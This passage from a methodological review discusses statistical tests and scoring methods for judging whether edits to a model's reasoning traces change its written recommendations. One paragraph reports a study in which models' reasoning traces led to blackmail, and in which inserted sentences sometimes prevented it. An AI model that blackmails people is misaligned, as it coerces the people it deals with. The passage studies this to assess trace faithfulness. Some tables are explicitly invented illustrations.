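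The statistic also leaves out the similarities among edited outputs. If similarity just means having the same label, the statistic therefore has the problem described above, and the test would miss an edit that made all the memos agree when the unedited ones are evenly split. Subtracting the average disagreement within both conditions and running the same permutation test on the result would fix this.

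Testing many edits produces false alarms. If 20 edits that do nothing are each tested at a cutoff of 0.05, the chance of at least one significant result is about 64 percent, assuming the tests are independent. Rauba and colleagues suggest dividing the cutoff by the number of tests, which gives 0.0025 here. With B shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1 / (1 + B), so reaching 0.0025 takes at least 399 shuffles.

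### When a paraphrase does as much as the edit

If answers differ more after an edit than they do between unedited runs, that shows the edit had an effect, but not that the change in meaning caused it. Changing "reserves will last through 2028" to "reserves will run out in 2026" also changes the wording, and any change in wording may affect the model's answer.

Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) show in *Compared to What?* how much this can matter for edits to prompts. Across 919 medical exam questions, DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 14.9 percent of the time when they swapped the patient's gender and 14.1 percent of the time when they paraphrased one sentence instead. The two rates were statistically indistinguishable, so the first isn't evidence that the model is especially sensitive to gender.

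The main experiment revisits a study that found that gender and writing style affected medical advice. It uses 100 patient descriptions, three yes-or-no questions about care, and two Llama models. The edits swap the patient's gender, remove it, add uncertain phrases such as "I think", or add colorful language. For each edited description, another model paraphrased the original, changing about the same share of tokens as the edit did. The shares had to match because paraphrasing more of the text changed more answers. As the share of changed tokens rose from 5 to 60 percent, the share of changed answers rose from 6 to 14 percent on one question and from 5 to 13 percent on another.

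Yang and colleagues compared each edit with its paraphrase on five measures, for a total of 120 tests. Only 5 were significant, all for colorful language with the smaller model. They also compared the edits with repeated samples from the unedited prompt. The next table shows how many of the six combinations of question and model had significant results for each edit. The last column counts a combination if any of the five measures was significant.

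| Edit to the description | Exceeds sampling variation | Also exceeds paraphrase |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gender swapped | 2 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Gender removed | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Uncertain phrases added | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Colorful language added | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |

So 14 effects exceeded sampling variation, but 12 of those did not exceed the effect of a paraphrase. The two comparisons use different statistics, and the paraphrase test is more demanding because the edit must change answers more than the paraphrase did, so the 12 effects aren't necessarily false. Yang and colleagues don't estimate how much of the gap between the two results comes from each difference. With 100 descriptions, the tests may also have missed small effects.

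The paraphrases also didn't always match the edits in how much text they changed. When an edit changed more than a fifth of the tokens, only 43 of 196 paraphrases came close to the target, and the rest changed too little. An overly aggressive baseline is therefore less likely to explain the negative results, but the positive results for colorful language are slightly weaker evidence.

The method can detect both large and small effects. After a gender swap, the smaller model changed its answer to "Is this patient male?" 87 percent of the time, 84 percentage points more than after a paraphrase. It also detected a small gender bias in Qwen3-32B's guesses of people's professions from 4,472 biographies. Swapping the gender changed the guess 0.7 percentage points more often than a paraphrase did.

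For edited traces, which of these baselines to use depends on the claim being tested. Suppose that changing the reserves figure reverses 30 percent of recommendations, and that rewording the sentence without changing the figure also reverses 30 percent. The memos depend on the text of the trace, which is enough for Jia and colleagues' definition of necessity. But there is no evidence that they depend on the reserves figure, so someone reading the trace to learn the model's reasons can't conclude that the figure was one of them. The paraphrase baseline is essential for testing whether the figure matters, but it is too strict for testing whether the trace matters at all.

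A directed score can sometimes separate the effect of an edit from that of a paraphrase. A paraphrase might turn as many "close" memos into "keep" memos as the reverse, whereas the edited figure should mostly push memos toward "close". The total number of reversals could be the same in both conditions even though only the edit lowered the share of "keep" memos. Yang and colleagues used a signed measure of this kind on the biographies and found that swapping the gender to female made the models less likely to guess "professor" over "nurse".

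### A range of harmless rewordings

One paraphrase may be unusual, and with enough samples even a trivial rewording can have a statistically significant effect. In *Testing for LLM response differences*, Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025) asked a Llama model whether the statistician R. A. Fisher was great, with and without periods in his initials. The model said "yes" an estimated 87.0 percent of the time to one version and 94.8 percent to the other, based on 168,700 answers to each. (The paper words the question slightly differently in different places, so the periods may not have been the only change.) The difference is significant by a standard test, although almost nobody would care about the change in wording that caused it.

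They therefore test a prompt against a set of harmless rewordings. For Fisher, the rewordings add "Professor", spell out his first name, or replace "was a" with "worked as a". The researcher estimates the share of "yes" answers for the prompt and for each rewording in a sample, then finds the smallest gap between the prompt and any of them. The prompt counts as different only if this gap exceeds a threshold. The test largely stopped flagging the periods but still reliably flagged a prompt that called Fisher a eugenicist. It needed more answers to flag one that called him a geneticist.

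This method would cost far too much to use on memos. Acharyya and colleagues collected more than 20 million one-word answers, which took about 100 hours on one processor and cost about $200. Their guarantee of at most 10 percent false alarms required at least 2 million answers. The guarantee also covers only yes-or-no outputs, so each memo would first need a yes-or-no label.

A smaller test uses the same main idea. The researcher writes 19 paraphrases of the trace and one real edit, then generates 20 memos from each, for a total of 400. If the edit were like another paraphrase, it would have a 1 in 20 chance of producing the smallest share of "keep" memos, ignoring ties. The test doesn't require an assumption about how much paraphrases usually affect the memos. It works only if the researcher has predicted the direction of the change and the paraphrases preserve the meaning.

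### Reusing the same random draws

Another approach removes random variation instead of measuring it. A language model chooses each token partly at random, so two memos can differ just because the random draws differed. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) reuses the draws behind an existing text to estimate what the model would have written after an intervention.

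At each position, the model gives every possible token a score. One way to sample is to add a random number from the Gumbel distribution to each score and choose the token with the highest total. This gives exactly the same probabilities as ordinary sampling, and all the randomness is in the added numbers. For an existing text, Ravfogel and colleagues sample a set of numbers that would have led the original model to write it, then run the changed model with the same numbers.

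In the clinic example, 54 percent of mixed pairs disagree when the runs are independent. If the runs shared random numbers, this could fall to as little as 30 percent, the difference between the two shares. In that case, each disagreement would be a memo whose recommendation the edit had reversed, and an edit that changed nothing would score 0. Sharing random numbers doesn't guarantee this result, but it would bring the score closer to what the researcher wants to measure.

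Ravfogel and colleagues intervened on models rather than on prompts or traces. In one experiment, they edited GPT2-XL, an older model, to place the Louvre in Rome instead of Paris. Continuations of unrelated Wikipedia sentences, at most 25 tokens long, still changed by about 10 to 15 percent. In a text about the Louvre, the edit moved the museum to Rome but also changed its founding date from 1308 to 1108 and made its founder a pope. One different token changes the model's scores for the next token, so small differences quickly add up.

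Outputs have much more room to differ in a memo of several hundred words. The method also ties each random number to a position in the text, so one extra word early in the edited memo shifts the numbers for every later word. After that, the two memos may vary almost as much as independent ones. There is also more than one way to use random numbers to sample from the same probabilities, and each can give a different answer about what the model would have written.

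The paraphrase baseline is still needed when the runs share random draws, because rewording the trace would also change the memo. Yang and colleagues therefore describe the two controls as complementary.

### From prompts to traces

| Study | What the researchers change | Outputs they compare |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Huang and colleagues | How much of a stored trace remains | Programs |
| Rauba and colleagues | The prompt or the model | Free text |
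| Yang and colleagues | The prompt | Yes-or-no and multiple-choice answers |
| Acharyya and colleagues | The prompt | Yes-or-no answers |
| Ravfogel and colleagues | The model | Short continuations |

Only Huang and colleagues change the trace. The permutation tests are easy to apply to memos because they require only two sets of outputs. Yang and colleagues' most sensitive measures are harder to apply because they use the probabilities of the possible answers at a single token. A memo has no such token, so the researcher has to estimate each answer's share by generating many memos.

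The control edit also needs more care in a trace, because a model may ignore text it wouldn't have written. *Thought Branches* inserted sentences expressing, for example, doubt or ethical concern into traces that led to blackmail. Handwritten sentences and sentences copied from other traces had little effect on how often the model went on to blackmail someone. Sentences the model itself produced at that point had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating the blackmail. About a quarter of the handwritten and copied sentences had no visible effect on the next part of the trace, compared with 11 percent of the model's own.

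A handwritten edit could therefore fail to beat the baseline because it looked out of place, even if the model relies on its trace. The edit and the control should at least come from the same writer. Von Recum and colleagues' experiments include a suitable pair of conditions, in which the same outside model adds either a reasonable next step to the trace or a faulty one. Comparing the two would separate the effect of the error from the effect of unfamiliar text. Their paraphrases would be a poor control for a one-step edit because they replace much more text.

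For the clinic, a full set of controls might give these results, with 50 memos in each condition:

| Condition (all invented) | Memos that recommend keeping the clinic |
| --- | --- |
| Prompt run again | 35 of 50 |
| Memo written again from the stored trace | 40 of 50 |
| Reserves sentence reworded | 37 of 50 |
| Reserves sentence changed to say the money runs out in 2026 | 20 of 50 |

The stored trace may be slightly more favorable to the clinic than most, so reruns could understate the effect of the edit. The fairest estimate is the 34-percentage-point gap between the last two rows (p ≈ 0.001). If the reworded sentence had given 22 memos instead of 37, the edit would still have differed clearly from regeneration, but the researcher would have had no good evidence that the date mattered.

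## Testing the scores on known changes of style and substance

Users of these scores also disagree about whether any of them can separate style from substance. Frias advises developers to treat a cosine threshold as a check on wording, while Zhang, Peng and Bollegala (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation*, recommend embedding-based scores for measuring variety of content. Researchers could settle the question by running a score on texts with known differences, but the result depends heavily on which differences the test includes.

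### Varying content while wording stays varied

Tevet and Berant (2020) ran an early test of this kind in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*. They studied diversity scores, which measure how much the texts in a set differ from one another. Many of these scores average the dissimilarity of every pair, so for two texts they amount to a divergence score.

Tevet and Berant asked crowdworkers for five responses to the same prompt, as different as possible in content and structure. Each worker then picked one response and reworded it five times. In one example, someone asks what they missed in the first 20 minutes. The set of different responses includes "Pretty much everything" and "Nothing, really", while the reworded set has five ways of saying "not much". The wording varies in both sets, but the content varies only in the first, so a good score should rate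 the first set as more diverse.

The tasks were ending a short story, replying to an online comment and continuing a three-word prompt. Tevet and Berant also built a harder version in which variety of wording could not be used to tell the two kinds of set apart. To build it, they sorted the sets by variety of wording, divided them into groups of 40, and drew equal numbers of each kind from every group. The table gives each score's accuracy with the best possible cutoff. Guessing would get about 50 percent.

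| Score | Stories | Replies | Prompts | Stories, wording matched | Replies, wording matched | Prompts, wording matched |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of distinct word sequences | 77% | 67% | 68% | 57% | 46% | 56% |
| Embedding similarity | 90% | 79% | 81% | 85% | 79% | 88% |
| Human ratings | 95% | 81% | 89% | 90% | 85% | 94% |

Embeddings do much better here than in most of Frias's tests, probably because the differences in content are so large. None of the sets pairs a text with a near copy that says the opposite. Tevet and Berant's observation that it is almost impossible to vary content without varying form is true of five distinct replies, but adding a single "not" can reverse a memo's meaning while barely changing its wording.

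They also tested the scores on temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's word choices are, and the ranking changed. The share of distinct word sequences had a rank correlation of 0.76 to 0.91 with temperature, compared with 0.69 to 0.81 for human ratings. They conclude that temperature mostly affects form. A researcher who chose the score most responsive to random variation would therefore have chosen one of the worst at detecting content.

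### How the test set can decide the winner

Zhang, Peng and Bollegala compared 12 diversity scores on sets of short sentences about everyday situations, such as a couple walking a dog. Some sets contained paraphrases of the same sentence, and others contained nonsense or sentences with shuffled words. GPT-4o rated the diversity of each set, and the researchers checked how often each score agreed with GPT-4o about which of two sets was more diverse.

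On sentences from GPT-4 Turbo, a score based on shared three-word sequences agreed 48 percent of the time, and the best embedding-based score agreed 81 percent of the time. Most of that gap came from the corrupted sentences, on which the word-based score agreed only 28 percent of the time. On well-formed sentences, the word-based score agreed 74 percent of the time and the embedding-based score 80 percent. On another dataset, where the task is to explain why a statement makes no sense, the two scores tied at 77 percent. The smaller gaps are more relevant to an intervention experiment, because models rarely write memos with the words out of order.

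GPT-4o's labels are also imperfect. They matched human choices 80.6 percent of the time on a sample of 70 pairs, and the researchers dropped pairs that GPT-4o rated almost equally, which removed many of the hard cases. In preliminary tests that asked GPT-4o directly which set was more diverse, it chose the second one 87 percent of the time, even though the researchers had randomized the order. Labels from a language model would be especially poor for comparing a judge with other scores, because the judge might make the same mistakes as the labeler.

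### Rewording compared with reformatting

The choice of stylistic changes matters too. In *AgentDiff*, Zhang and Guo (2026) edited questions for AI agents, which here means models that solve a problem in steps and sometimes take actions. Two kinds of edit reworded the question, by paraphrasing it or substituting synonyms. The other three changed its presentation, by reordering sentences, reformatting the text or adding an irrelevant sentence. Zhang and Guo call the two rewordings "meaning-bearing" because they replace words that carry meaning, but none of the five edits was supposed to change the correct answer.

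The main experiment used ten models, 1,530 questions and about 11,150 edited versions. To compare edits of similar size, Zhang and Guo grouped the versions by how much text had changed and drew equal numbers of each type from every group. Rewording changed the final answer more often than changing the presentation did, by an average of 19.7 percentage points. Rewording changed the answer more often in 64 of 68 combinations of model, task and setup.

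The size of this gap is very uncertain:

- A model with 3 billion parameters wrote the rewordings and one with 7 billion checked them, while a program made the presentation changes. Some rewordings may have accidentally changed the question.
- Without the Qwen models, the gap falls to 11.1 points. The 20 Qwen combinations must therefore average about 40 points.
- On a larger Qwen model that Zhang and Guo had held back for a final test, the gap was only about 1 point, even on the tasks where they expected one.
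- A separate table covers 28 "original" combinations, and only 14 of them have a positive gap. If these belong to the 68, the two results conflict.

The paper reports no rerun baseline, but this omission is less serious than in Khanzadeh's audit. Random variation between runs should raise both rates of changed answers by similar amounts, so it mostly cancels out in the gap between them.

Zhang and Guo also compared the agents' steps in 1,800 runs of the held-back model. The first step stayed about equally close to the original after either type of edit. From the second step on, steps were 6 to 9 points less similar to the originals after a rewording than after a change of presentation. They call this delayed drift "stealth divergence". It could matter for edited traces because a check of only the next step would miss it.

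But the drift may partly be stylistic. An agent that repeats words from the question will copy the new synonyms into its steps, so they look different even if the reasoning is the same. One of the paper's measures counts a step as changed unless it matches an original step word for word. By that measure, the effect of rewording clearly lasted longer on only one of the three tasks in the main experiment.

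These results are still a reason to include rewordings in any test of a score. If the only stylistic changes are bullet points and headings, the test may be too easy.

### A validation procedure for edited traces

No study seems to have compared embedding distance, a judge and extraction on the same outputs from edited traces. The closest papers compare embedding scores with a judge in other settings. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) alters a model's internal state to make its answers honest or respectful again. Embedding similarity to the model's normal answers peaked at about the same layers as the judge's ratings. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, replacing the judge with an embedding score did not change the relative performance of the methods. However, two scores can agree on averages while both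 are wrong about many pairs of answers.

A researcher could make the three-way comparison as follows:

1. Take real memos from the experiment, so that the test has the same length, format and subject matter.
2. Write four variants of each: a near copy and a full rewording that keep its advice, and a near copy and a full rewording that change it. This is the layout of Frias's corpus.
3. Match length and lexical overlap, so that the two near copies differ from the original by about the same amount, and so do the two rewordings.
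4. Have several people label every pair without knowing which variant it contains.
5. Set the cutoffs and prompts on some of the pairs, then run all three scores on the rest.
6. Report false alarms (stylistic changes that a score counts as substantive) and misses (substantive changes that it does not detect) separately.

Results for weakened recommendations, dropped requirements, new dates and reversals should also be reported separately, because judges' accuracy can depend on the type of edit. When *C2-Faith* (2026) replaced one step of a mathematical solution with a plausible but illogical one, judges' accuracy ranged from 81 to 100 percent across types of edit. How similar the new step looked to the old one did not explain the differences.

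Matching the style of two memos that give different advice is harder than rewording one memo. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) has GPT-4.1 write two responses with different answers in the same style, then checks whether everything except the answer is identical. This would work for a short memo. For longer ones, it may be easier to generate many variants and keep those that match, as Tevet and Berant did with their sets.

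People need to label the pairs because a writer may not make the change they intended. In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026), four language researchers checked 282 claims that a model had been told to rewrite without changing the meaning. They agreed that changes of meaning were uncommon but disagreed about which claims had changed. Labelers should judge whether the council would act differently, not whether the style changed. When Tevet and Berant asked people to rate only variety of form, the ratings still correlated with variety of content (0.35 to 0.56).

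Someone outside the project should write the pairs for the final test, because Frias's repairs looked much better on the first set of examples than on the separately written set. A few pairs of identical memos are also useful, since any difference a score shows between them is an error. Aksoy and colleagues included a check like this for their judges. The test also needs enough pairs of each kind, because even a perfect result on 30 pairs only suggests that the miss rate is below about 10 percent. A score that misses one change in ten would still detect all 30 changes about 4 percent of the time.

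### Equal accuracy, opposite errors

Suppose the test has 50 pairs of each kind and gives these results:

| Score (all results invented) | False alarms, near copies | False alarms, rewordings | Misses, near copies | Misses, rewordings | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Embedding distance | 0 of 50 | 44 of 50 | 45 of 50 | 6 of 50 | 52.5% |
| Judge | 2 of 50 | 8 of 50 | 24 of 50 | 16 of 50 | 75% |
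| List of claims | 10 of 50 | 30 of 50 | 4 of 50 | 6 of 50 | 75% |

The judge and the list of claims are equally accurate, but the judge misses 40 percent of substantive changes, while the list of claims raises a false alarm on 40 percent of stylistic ones. If f is the false-alarm rate, m the miss rate and t the true share of memos with a substantive change, the share that a score reports is

R = t(1 − m) + (1 − t)f

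With the same mix of near copies and rewordings as in the test, the scores would report:

| Score | If no memos changed in substance | If half did | If all did |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Embedding distance | 44% | 46.5% | 49% |
| Judge | 10% | 35% | 60% |
| List of claims | 40% | 65% | 90% |

If half the memos changed, a team using the judge would conclude that the model often ignores its trace, while a team using the list of claims would conclude that the model usually relies on it. Embedding distance comes closest to the truth, but only by chance, because it gives nearly the same figure however many memos changed.

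Comparing the edited memos with a control removes some of this bias. If m and f are the same in both conditions, the difference between the reported shares is the true difference multiplied by (1 − m − f). This factor is 0.5 for the judge and the list of claims, so a true rise of 40 points would appear as 20 with either method. A researcher could divide by 0.5 to recover the true figure. The factor for embedding distance is 0.05, so dividing by it would turn a random error of 1 point into an error of 20.

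The correction fails if the edit also affects how the model words its memos. Suppose the control memos are near copies of the original, the edited ones are full rewordings, and the advice is the same in all of them. The list of claims would still show changes in 20 percent of the control memos and 60 percent of the edited ones, so the results for near copies and rewordings need to stay separate.

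### Rewriting both memos in a neutral style

One possible fix is to have a language model rewrite both memos in the same plain style before scoring them. Models tend to standardize style. In *Voice Under Revision* (2026), three models rewrote personal narratives. Simply asking them to rewrite the text shifted 13 markers of style by an average of 1.16 standard deviations, about as much as asking them to improve it.

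The rewriting may also change the advice. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, had three models revise 86 student essays about self-driving cars. One student wrote that the perks did not outweigh the cons, so "perhaps America is not ready". A model told to fix only the grammar wrote that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. It also dropped "perhaps" and added a condition about efficient implementation. Abdulhai and colleagues measured the overall shift with embeddings, so some of it may be a change of style, but this example is clearly a change of substance.

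Errors like this could distort the scores in either direction. The rewriter creates a false alarm if it reverses a comparison in one memo, and it hides a real change if it turns both "should keep the clinic open" and "could consider keeping the clinic open" into "keep the clinic open".

Studies of self-preference, a judge's bias toward its own answers, suggest that neutral rewriting has limited benefits. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) had a separate model rewrite both competing answers in one style. One judge's bias fell from 8.4 percent to 7.2 or 5.9 percent, depending on the style. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025), the judge itself paraphrased only its competitor's answer, and its bias increased. Both studies measured which answer a judge preferred, so they don't show how well rewriting would work for detecting changed advice. They do suggest having a separate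 model rewrite both memos.

Neutral rewriting is worth using if, on the validation set, it lowers false alarms on reworded memos without causing more misses when advice is weakened or made conditional.

### Separating style and content in vectors

Another idea is to split each memo's vector into a style part and a content part, and compare only the content parts. Wibisono and Wang (2026), in *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments*, needed a split like this to study which changes of style affect readers' behavior. They first tested two existing encoders designed to represent style, using simple food and drink reviews. A classifier could tell from the vectors whether a review was about food or drink 97 percent of the time for one encoder and 96 percent for the other, so the vectors still contained a lot of content.

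Their own method trains the two parts on examples that share content or share style, and requires that the parts together can reconstruct the original vector. It worked almost perfectly on the simple reviews, where the content part identified food or drink every time and the style part did so 52 percent of the time, close to guessing. But on 20,000 news headlines the separation largely failed, because the style part mostly captured grammatical structure. Moving one-sentence restaurant reviews into another style usually preserved their content, though some results had errors in grammar or meaning.

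Even the successful case would need a different definition of style for memos, because it counted whether a review was positive or negative as style, whereas a memo's support for the clinic is substance. The method also assumes that any content can appear in any style, but a model might use cautious language mainly when it recommends closing a clinic. *Style or Content?* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) found a related problem: style classifiers trained on texts whose content differed by style performed worse when content no longer indicated the style. The paper used parallel Bible translations, which express the same verses in different styles, to control for this.

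Making vectors less sensitive to style also doesn't guarantee that they reflect changes in substance. In Adeola's experiment, training almost eliminated the penalty for longer rewrites (the correlation between length and the encoder's margin went from −0.43 to −0.02), but the encoder still ranked most of the altered near copies above the faithful rewrites.

### Combining scores

Combining the invented judge and list of claims would leave accuracy at 75 percent, even if their errors were independent. Counting a memo as changed when either score flags it would lower misses to 4 percent but raise false alarms to 46 percent. Requiring both to flag it would do the reverse.

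Combining the two scores is more useful for deciding which memos people should read. The scores would agree on 58 percent of the pairs, and when they agreed they would be right about 93 percent of the time. A person could read the other 42 percent or, since that is still a lot of reading, read a random sample of them and estimate the rest.

The 93 percent figure is too high if both scores tend to be wrong on the same pairs. For example, both might fail to detect a weakened recommendation, especially if the same language model judges the memos and matches their claims. So the people reading the memos should also check some of the pairs on which the scores agree.

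*Fantastic Metrics and How to Find Them* (2026) gives a way to decide whether to add a second score. It collects separate human ratings of style and factual content, then measures how much of those ratings one score captures that another misses. For memos, a second score that captures nothing new about the advice would add work and false confidence. A fitted combination, like Frias's mix of cosine similarity and lexical overlap, also needs to be tested on separately written examples.
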